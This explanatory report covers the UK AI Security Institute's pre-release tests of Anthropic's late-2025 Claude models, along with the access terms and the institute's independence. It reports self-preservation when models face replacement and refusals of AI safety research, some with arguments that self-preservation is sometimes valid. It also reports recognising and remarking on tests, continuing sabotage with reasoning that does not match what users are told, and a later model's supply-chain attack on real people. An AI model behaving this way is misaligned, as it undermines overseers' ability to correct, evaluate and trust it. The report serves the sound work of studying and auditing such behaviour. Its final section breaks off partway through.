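# How the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's late-2025 Claude models before release

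## What is the UK AI Security Institute, and on what terms did Anthropic give it access?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most advanced AI models and researches how to reduce their risks. It tests some models before their public release, by arrangement with the companies that built them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has made such arrangements since 2024. In September and November 2025, it gave AISI unreleased versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and it included AISI's summaries of the results in the documents it published with the two models.

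A system card is a document that Anthropic issues with each new model family, covering what the model can do, its known limitations, its training and the results of safety tests. Pre-release access, which official sources often call "pre-deployment" access, is permission for an outsider to use a model before the public can. The outsider usually works on a snapshot, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. The company may keep changing the model afterwards, so the released version can differ from the one the outsider tested. Safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

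### Origin and status

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that a state body should test AI models because the leading companies were running most evaluations of their own models, outsiders could not verify the results, and national security tests require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers listed four areas for early testing: abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as hacking or acquiring weapons; effects on society; the strength of safeguards; and loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to their attempts to intervene.

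DSIT also said that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it cannot publish all of its results because they often contain sensitive material.

Ministers have since had several chances to announce stronger powers for AISI and have not done so. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and mentioned no new functions. In January 2026, the government was asked what it could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI judged that a model seriously risked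 helping people to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited procurement law, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, and legislation on chemical and biological incidents. Narayan described AISI as working "in partnership with AI labs" and did not name any power AISI itself had. AISI does have a good deal of testing experience. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, before and after release. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described this work as "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

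Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that "Security" better reflected a focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic.

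AISI was part of DSIT throughout 2025, so DSIT was the responsible department when both Claude models were tested. On 22 July 2026, the prime minister reorganised the central departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) states that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office and DSIT's functions went to other departments. The institute's page on the government website now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded in September 2026 to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

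### The 2024 tests and the 2025 memorandum

AISI's work on Claude goes back at least to June 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that it had given the institute the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet for safety evaluation before release. A much better documented evaluation followed that October, when AISI and its American counterpart (then the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) jointly tested an upgraded version of the model. They shared initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October, and published the results four weeks later.

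US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests of the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and of the strength of its safeguards. Their technical report describes how they used what it calls a limited period of access. Staff first tried preliminary versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that might have held the model back. They then corrected their prompts and test environments before running the full set. For many tasks they set the model up as an agent, so it could run commands and use software tools over a series of steps until it finished or ran out of time.

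The two institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version and two OpenAI models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records that AISI set the model 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them privately developed. (NIST is the US standards agency that houses the American institute.) The model solved 36% of tasks at the level AISI calls "cybersecurity apprentice", against 29% for the best comparison model. It scored 47% against 35% on general reasoning tasks and 66% against 64% on software engineering, though the institutes warned that small differences like the last one might fall within the margin of error. Both institutes could routinely get past the version of the safeguards they tested.

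AISI withheld its biology findings, so the only published biology results are from the American testers. The report otherwise gives the number of tasks, how they were scored and how uncertain each average is. It cautions readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release, and notes that an updated version might perform differently. The testers expected ordinary users, with more time, to find further ways around the safeguards. A year later, the summaries for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 appeared in Anthropic's own system cards instead.

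The 2024 report briefly mentions the two institutes' "agreements with leading AI companies", which were to allow further testing after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* had already announced the American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

The nearest British equivalent is the agreement in the February 2025 press release, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February. Most of it concerns the use of AI in public services, scientific research, supply chains and support for start-ups. Only one clause deals with AISI. In it, the department and Anthropic undertake, through the company's existing partnership with the institute, to "continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can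 do and what security risks they pose, and to work on reducing those risks.

The word "continue" shows that the partnership was older than the memorandum. The clause doesn't promise pre-release access, name any models, set a period for testing, or specify who may publish the findings. Even a firmer clause would have had no legal force, because the memorandum ends by stating that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The final phrase protects any binding contract that might exist elsewhere, but it is standard legal caution and not evidence that there was one.

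### What Anthropic provided

The fullest description of access in practice is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, the same month the company released Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, the "voluntary work" began with consultations and grew into a continuing partnership in which both governments' testers could use the company's systems at various stages of a model's development. Much of the work concerned Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and stopping jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it ought to refuse). The testers examined several versions of this system on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before Anthropic released those models, and continued with newer versions afterwards.

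Anthropic provided prototypes of safeguards before they went live, so Anthropic could still fix any weaknesses before customers relied on them. It also supplied models in several configurations, from no protections to the full set. When a protected model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn that the safeguard worked that time, but little about what the model could have done without it. Anthropic therefore included "helpful-only" variants, which comply with requests an ordinary version would refuse, so that testers could measure dangerous capabilities directly.

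Along with the models, Anthropic gave the testers internal documents covering the architecture of the safeguards, their known vulnerabilities, its safeguards reports, and its detailed content policies, which included particular prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. It did this so that the testers could work more efficiently by starting with the most likely weak points. The testers also had live access to classifier scores, which rate how suspicious the filter finds a piece of text. The scores showed them how close each attempt came to succeeding, whereas an ordinary user sees at most that the system has blocked a request. During the busiest phases, the two sides were in contact daily and held frequent technical meetings.

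The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, in one case by restructuring their design. It also credits the two institutes with advice on what evidence its risk assessments needed and how to monitor a model in use.

AISI confirmed the outline of this access in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" and said that both companies had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards. It referred readers to the companies' own posts for specifics, so the itemised list comes only from Anthropic.

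That list is a limited guide to the tests of late 2025. Anthropic described AISI's and CAISI's access together, without saying what each received. The work it reported aimed to stop people from misusing a model, not to find out whether the model itself would misbehave, and the models it named came before Sonnet 4.5. AISI may well have had the same materials for the later models, but the September account does not show this.

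In a summary of its practices last updated in July 2026, Anthropic states that outside evaluations use API access, meaning the evaluator's software sends requests to a model over a connection Anthropic provides. If a test qualifies, Anthropic also turns on a setting that prevents it from storing the content. If AISI's tests worked this way, the institute had deep access without ever holding a copy of the model, and Anthropic could end that access by closing the connection.

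### The agreement behind the access

In the September 2025 account, Anthropic wrote that the two institutes had evaluated its classifiers "as part of our respective agreements with CAISI and AISI". Anthropic's agreement with AISI was probably separate from the February memorandum, which contains no terms for testing.

Neither side appears to have published the testing agreement. The official record contains only indirect evidence of it, which is hard to reconcile. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' new jobs, considered Sunak's appointment as a paid adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) describes the government's dealings with the company. It covers the memorandum, which the committee called "non-binding", and a research partnership from July 2025, but no agreement on testing. The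 Cabinet Office told the committee that the government's agreements with Anthropic came after Sunak left office in July 2024. If that holds for testing too, AISI examined the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a formal agreement and later signed one that ACOBA's account omits.

Parliament has not obtained the terms either. In January 2026 a member asked whether AISI had received pre-release access to the latest models from Anthropic and three other companies. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give "a running commentary" on such access, citing commercial and security reasons. Asked two months later about the government's deals with AI companies, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, directed readers to the government website for the "full details" of the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For Anthropic, the only terms published there are in the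 single clause of February 2025.

Freedom of information law offers another route, and it covers the institute's records. In September 2024, DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) disclosed some of the information a requester had sought about an AISI conference a week earlier. No comparable request for the Anthropic agreement has come to light, though one may exist, since departments do not publish every answer they give. The reasons Narayan gave Parliament suggest the grounds on which officials would resist disclosure.

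It is therefore unknown whether any part of the agreement binds either side. Both call the work voluntary, but a company can enter an arrangement freely and still accept enforceable duties under it, on confidentiality for example. It is also unknown which models the agreement covers, how long before a release AISI must receive them, whether AISI may publish its findings without Anthropic's consent, and whether Anthropic has to respond to them. There is no public record of how either party could end the agreement, or of what happened to it when AISI left DSIT.

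## What did the institute test in late 2025, and what did it find?

AISI's published results for both models come from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. The joint tests of 2024 mostly measured ability, which a model demonstrates by completing a task such as a hacking challenge. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a short account of the work on Opus 4.5, describes alignment tests as at an early stage and scientifically much harder than tests of ability.

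### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the threat of replacement

Anthropic gave AISI access to a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and released the model on 29 September. AISI's summary takes up about a page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model. AISI called the work a preliminary exploration. It put the model in situations where it discovers or is told that another system will replace it. A model that resisted replacement would be difficult to correct or retire.

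AISI built its scenarios on a pre-release version of an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, evidently Petri, which Anthropic published the following month. It also drew on Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment, a set of contrived scenarios that tempt a model into extreme acts such as blackmail. AISI then used an automated judge, which it had designed and validated, to determine whether the model had acted to preserve its current state.

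Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. AISI gave only these ratios, so the 3.3-fold reduction could be a fall from 60% of scenarios to 18%, or from 3% to 1%. A remaining rate of 18% would be much more worrying than 1%. When Sonnet 4.5 did act to preserve itself, it tended to give other reasons, such as security concerns or doubts that the replacement was legitimate, and it often pointed out its own conflict of interest. AISI varied key features of the scenarios to check these findings, but described this as a first step.

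In 16.6% of the scenarios, the model also commented without prompting that it was being evaluated, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic saw this in its own tests too. In one of them, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion, then switching to the opposite view as soon as the model offered some nuance. Sonnet 4.5 replied that people do not change their minds that way and that it thought the user was testing it.

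When AISI asked the models directly to tell evaluations from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors, even though it mentioned being tested far more often. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 may therefore have recognised just as many tests without saying so, a possibility Anthropic raised about its earlier models.

In October, between the two AISI rounds, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which AISI did not test beforehand. The model's *System Card* (2025) states that Anthropic had not arranged pre-release tests with government partners because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

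### Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated AI company

AISI tested a snapshot of Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on 13 November. Anthropic released the model on 24 November and included AISI's summary in the model's *System Card* (2025). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full and adds results for Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

This time AISI tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. The large AI companies already use their models for research. A model that quietly weakened a safeguard or planted a bug in a monitoring system could make later models more dangerous.

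AISI built its tests on Petri, in which one AI model, the evaluator, simulates everything around the model under test. The evaluator writes that model's instructions, plays the human user, and makes up the output when the model runs a command. AISI always used Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator, even when it was also the model under test. If the tested model refuses a task or says the situation looks like a test, the evaluator can rewind the conversation and try another approach, so one run can have several branches.

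AISI found that the standard version of Petri often produced unconvincing scenes, in which the evaluator invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake output, or wrote messages that no real user would send. AISI therefore built its own scaffold (the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools) to imitate a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that Anthropic staff might use internally. The testers intercepted the requests that the real Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied its tools and working patterns.

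Each scenario combined four choices:

- the aim of the research
- the method the model had to use
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user

In one possible combination, a researcher who wants to stop models from raising false alarms about wrongdoing asks the tested model to write data for its own training. A model sabotaging this work could write data that looks suitable but has little effect.

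Automated graders flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. AISI staff then read flagged transcripts and judged them all to be false alarms, mostly cases where the model had chosen a poor approach but given a reasonable justification. AISI concluded that it had found no sabotage by any of the four models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the graders were hard to tune without a confirmed case to check them against, and that human reviewers might never have seen sabotage the graders missed. They also do not state how many runs they did, so readers cannot calculate how high the true rate could be.

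Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The aim of the research affected refusals the most. The two newer Claude models refused safety-related work far more often than ordinary work such as improving a model's mathematics. They sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation was valid in some circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. They also objected to helping with their own training without human approval, although the overall refusal rate was no different when the research concerned another model.

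The same thing happened in AISI's everyday work. When a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text describing the study's scenarios, it declined because the research involved deception.

A company can see a refusal and respond to it. But a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the finding of no sabotage depends on the branches in which the models agreed to work. Those branches made up a smaller share for Anthropic's two newest models at the time.

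Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. When the models answered without reasoning, the rates were 12.7% for Opus 4.5 and 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. When they first wrote out their reasoning, the rates were 17.1% and 36.3%. But when AISI asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling tests from real use, by two to three percentage points in some settings. Anthropic found that the released version expressed somewhat more awareness of being tested than the snapshot AISI had used, so the improvement in the public model was probably smaller than in these results.

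### Why the percentages differ between tests

Sonnet 4.5's rate was 16.6% in September and 26.5% or 36.3% in November. AISI changed both the scenarios and the way it counted between the two rounds, so the higher November rates don't show that the model became more suspicious. In September, AISI counted comments in the model's outputs during scenes about replacement. In November, it counted any mention of a possible test or trick, even a hypothetical one, in the outputs or the written reasoning, and averaged the results over all branches of a conversation.

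Because of these changes, Opus 4.5's 17.1% with reasoning is not directly comparable to Sonnet 4.5's 16.6% from September. In November, when both models faced the same scenarios and counting rules, Opus 4.5's rate of mentioning tests was less than half of Sonnet 4.5's.

AISI warned in September that the absolute numbers did not indicate how often a behaviour would occur in normal use. It wrote that only the relative differences between models, in settings designed to bring out the behaviour, were meaningful.

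Even relative differences can change from one set of tests to another. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that also tested Sonnet 4.5 before release, counted unambiguous references to being evaluated. The rates it reported in the system card were much higher.

| Tester | Setting | Sonnet 4.5 | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, September | Threat of replacement | 16.6% | Sonnet 4: 3.5%; Opus 4.1: 1.6% |
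| AISI, November | Safety research, no reasoning | 26.5% | Opus 4.5: 12.7% |
| AISI, November | Safety research, with reasoning | 36.3% | Opus 4.5: 17.1% |
| Apollo Research, September | Apollo's own evaluations | 58% | Opus 4.1: 22% |

AISI and Apollo both found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.1. It did so about ten times as often in AISI's results but less than three times as often in Apollo's, so the results don't establish a single true ratio.

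Anthropic's own figures can also mislead when compared directly. It reported that Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audit, and a month later it reported 9% for Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic also said that Haiku 4.5's rate was somewhat higher than Sonnet 4.5's when it scored both on the same measure.

### How evaluation awareness weakens a good result

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave as well in real use. Apollo found some evidence of this in Sonnet 4.5. In at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed strong awareness of being evaluated. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

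AISI's September summary has no comparable breakdown. The model that acted to preserve itself least often also mentioned tests most often, and the published figures don't show whether suspecting a test made it behave better. Anthropic's experience with Haiku 4.5 is another reason for caution. Haiku behaved almost perfectly in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios but often remarked that they looked like tests, so Anthropic declined to count the result as significant evidence of safety. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 had reacted similarly, and AISI had based its September scenarios partly on the same material.

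Anthropic still maintained that Sonnet 4.5 was generally very safe in the areas it had studied. It said the model behaved much the same in training, in evaluations and in trial use by staff and outsiders, and showed no suspicion in many of the less obvious test scenarios. This is reasonable evidence about common kinds of misbehaviour but less useful for sabotage, because ordinary trial use may offer few of the high-stakes opportunities AISI was trying to simulate.

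The rate of mentions is an imperfect measure because it misses suspicions that a model never expresses and includes passing remarks that don't affect its behavior. Souly and colleagues found that models often said they might be in a test, then went on with the task, reasoning confidently as if the situation were real.

AISI made its simulations more realistic and then measured how realistic they were. It collected records of its own staff using Claude Code for everyday work, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks again in its scaffold to produce simulated records of the same kinds of work. It then showed models one real and one simulated record and asked which was more likely to be from an evaluation. Most models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time. In a separate comparison on the sabotage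 scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 judged AISI's version more realistic than standard Petri 74% of the time.

The near-chance result applies only to everyday tasks. All the Claude models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often on the grounds that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. AISI therefore separates awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment, which it had mostly dealt with, from awareness that comes from the task itself. The second kind may be unavoidable. AISI argues that models given the same tasks in real use would become suspicious there too, so the test would still be a fair guide to their behaviour.

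This argument is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the tasks do match. AISI's real records came from its own staff's coding, not from safety research inside an AI company. The sabotage scenarios might have stood out less if AISI had compared them with records of that research. AISI also acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, or in response to a trigger that the testers had not tried. Making the tests more realistic would not be enough to solve this problem.

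### Later results with the same method

By April 2026 AISI had expanded the test to 297 scenarios and was running models inside Claude Code. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* gives results for four newer Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again, no model started to sabotage research on its own. Refusals had almost disappeared in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

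AISI added a test in which sabotage is already under way. It used a separate model to write the early steps of a sabotage attempt, cut the record off partway, and gave it to the tested model as if it were that model's own work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI considers this evidence less direct than the results of the unprompted test because a model may never face such a situation in practice, though it could if it took over a task from another model.

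Kirk, Souly and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 had the apparent best result, a score of zero, but that its snapshot also mentioned tests unusually often. They checked one alternative explanation, that models were noticing that someone else had written the earlier steps, and found that models rarely noticed this.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a reason to discount its good behaviour, but not to excuse its bad behaviour. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, a later model, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations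 where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

In a test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The 96% came from a different test than Opus 4.5's 12.7% and 17.1%, so it does not show a precise increase. But it does create a new practical difficulty, because testers could set aside the Opus 4.5 runs that mentioned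 a test and still have most of their data, while doing the same with Mythos 5.2 would leave them with almost no data.

How often a model suspects a test also doesn't show how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, tools that read the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

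## How independent was the testing, and how was it reported?

Anthropic was the first to publish AISI's results for both models. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, it explained that AISI and Apollo Research had sent summaries of their initial findings for it to reproduce. It set these apart from its own text, and did the same with AISI's summary for Opus 4.5. In both AISI summaries, a public name in square brackets replaces AISI's original name for the model, presumably an internal code name. In comments around the summaries, Anthropic called the Sonnet 4.5 findings "generally consistent with our own understanding of this model" and wrote that AISI's conclusions about Opus 4.5 matched its own impression of the same snapshot.

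AISI published a post about the Opus 4.5 tests on 26 November 2025, two days after Anthropic released the model, and the full case study in April 2026. There is no known similar AISI account of the September tests, so one page in Anthropic's system card is the only known source for the self-preservation results.

AISI's own publications include caveats that its summary in the Opus 4.5 system card left out. The summary reported no instances of sabotage, but Souly and colleagues add that staff had checked by hand only a subset of the runs that automated graders flagged. Both the case study and AISI's post also warn that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which is probably the most serious limit on the result. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed the warning. AISI had only a few days between the end of testing and the release to write its summary.

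### Results that have not appeared

The government testers, AISI and CAISI, did more work on Opus 4.5 than the system card reports. Anthropic wrote that they had assessed four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber capabilities; misalignment; and its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applied to the released model. It did not say which institute covered which area.

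The card has a section on AISI's misalignment tests and another on CAISI's work on biological risks. It has no section on other AISI results, and the cyber results come from Anthropic's own challenges and a public benchmark. AISI probably helped test the safeguards, since it had been doing that work with Anthropic for months. It may also have tested the model's weapons and cyber capabilities, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but Anthropic's wording doesn't establish this.

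AISI could have included any such results in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published on 18 December 2025. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards among the report's subjects. But techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains that the report combined results from more than 30 models to show general trends. Readers therefore can't extract a result for Opus 4.5.

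There is good reason to keep some findings secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon, or of which jailbreak works, would be useful to an attacker. According to a summary, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, supports giving outsiders access to sensitive models, but under controls that guard against theft of intellectual property, tampering and weaponisation.

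This argument justifies only some of the omissions. AISI or Anthropic could have stated which areas AISI tested, and whether it found a serious problem, without describing the problem. Publishing the number of runs behind the sabotage result, or the actual rates behind the September ratios, would not help an attacker either. It is unclear whether AISI chose to omit these figures or had agreed to omit them.

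### Who controlled what

Anthropic chose which version of each model to supply. It called the Sonnet 4.5 snapshots "late" in its own text, but AISI's summary has "an early snapshot" in brackets. Both could be accurate, because a version from a week before release is late in training but still earlier than the final model. Apollo's summary has the same bracketed phrase, which suggests that Anthropic supplied the wording. Anthropic reported no significant differences between these snapshots and the released model in the behaviours that it or the two outside testers had studied.

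The released version of Opus 4.5 voiced more awareness of being tested than the version AISI tested, and was somewhat less prone to refuse requests unnecessarily. A model that refuses less may take on more of the research in AISI's scenarios and so have more chances to sabotage it. Based on its own testing, Anthropic expected that AISI's tests would still find no sabotage in the final model. AISI ran one comparison with the released version because of unspecified "availability issues", and reported that the two versions were very similar on other measures of their ability to recognise tests. It has not published a repeat of the sabotage tests on the released model.

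AISI had only about a week with each model, and Anthropic acknowledged that the outside testers had written their Sonnet 4.5 summaries on "fairly short notice". AISI may have had a head start with Opus 4.5, because Souly and colleagues say they designed some scenarios after working with an earlier snapshot. Such short periods are normal in the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, reports that independent testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch. It also cites AISI's and CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as an example of deeper access than most outsiders get.

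AISI had the most freedom in choosing what to test. Anthropic gave it Opus 4.5 for "open-ended testing, at their discretion" of behaviour related to misalignment. AISI chose to test whether the model would sabotage safety research, and wrote its own scenarios, many of them set inside Anthropic.

AISI relied partly on Anthropic's tools. It built on Petri in both rounds and used an Anthropic model to run the November simulations. Anthropic ran similar automated audits, so both testers could have missed the same problems. Their agreement about Opus 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were unrelated. AISI did reduce its reliance on Anthropic's tools by using its own judge in September and its own scaffold in November, and it openly criticised the realism of standard Petri.

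Anthropic also let AISI read the Claude models' full written reasoning, which AISI did not have for GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but Souly and colleagues caution that they could see less of its reasoning. This access made the tests of the Claude models more thorough, because a plan for sabotage might show up in a model's reasoning.

The summaries appear to be in AISI's own words, apart from the bracketed names, and Anthropic printed the limits that AISI placed on its findings. But without seeing the testing agreement, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic could have asked for changes.

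### Independent of Anthropic's money, dependent on its models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded, and there is no sign that Anthropic paid for the tests. AISI argues that outside evaluations are often legitimate because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts they would face in industry.

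AISI's record supports this view. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which would be unlikely if AISI were protecting developers. Anthropic also committed to giving AISI and CAISI a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report on Opus 4.5, an internal assessment of whether the model has dangerous abilities. That would let AISI examine Anthropic's reasoning as well as its model. However, Anthropic wrote that the institutes "will" receive the report, so it probably came too late to guide their tests.

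The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also a partner to the companies it tests. It says its work on safeguards is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, told The Star that when staff share a problem with a company, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." This arrangement can make models safer before anyone is harmed, but the public doesn't learn from it what the problem was or whether the company solved it, as they might from an auditor's published report.

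*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. AISI needs access to Anthropic's next model, though not its money, and the two were in daily contact during the busiest safeguards work. Anthropic can withhold that access, and *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that it did so with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. There is no evidence that this pressure affected either 2025 summary. Both include results that were awkward for Anthropic, such as Sonnet 4.5's frequent comments about being tested and both models' refusals to help with safety research.

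Most critics object to AISI's position rather than the quality of its work. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI "highly effective" but reliant on the goodwill of AI companies. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found that it still relied on voluntary cooperation, as summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's "invaluable work" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They still listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, so they evidently did not think AISI's testing had filled that gap.

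*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) objects more broadly that when evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, people come to expect evaluation to serve mainly the developers' needs. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside the companies, and that tensions over publishing the findings had already arisen.

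### The government as a customer

The British government also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic. After the two signed the memorandum in February 2025, DSIT selected the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant runs on Claude, and its first task is to help people find work. Anthropic said in its announcement that it and DSIT had been working on AI for public services since signing the memorandum. Both rounds of testing took place during that period, while AISI was part of DSIT.

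A department that plans to offer Claude to the public has some reason to hope for good test results, and also reason to want to learn about faults before the public encounters them. Nothing in the public record shows that the project influenced AISI's work. But Anthropic cited its work with AISI in the announcement, and said that the safeguards and evaluation frameworks they had developed together informed how Claude was used in the public sector. Anthropic was therefore using AISI's tests to reassure the public about a government project, although AISI says its tests are not safety certificates.

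The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent arm's-length body, which would put more distance between the testers and ministers. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, which separated it from the department that had chosen Anthropic, but it remains inside central government.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised a related concern about another public body in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She objected that Matt Clifford was taking a senior job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, and called this "a clear conflict of interest". Her letter contained no complaint about AISI.

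### How METR's review compares

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has carried out a more open form of outside review. In early 2026 it examined Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company argued that harmful actions by the model itself were very unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

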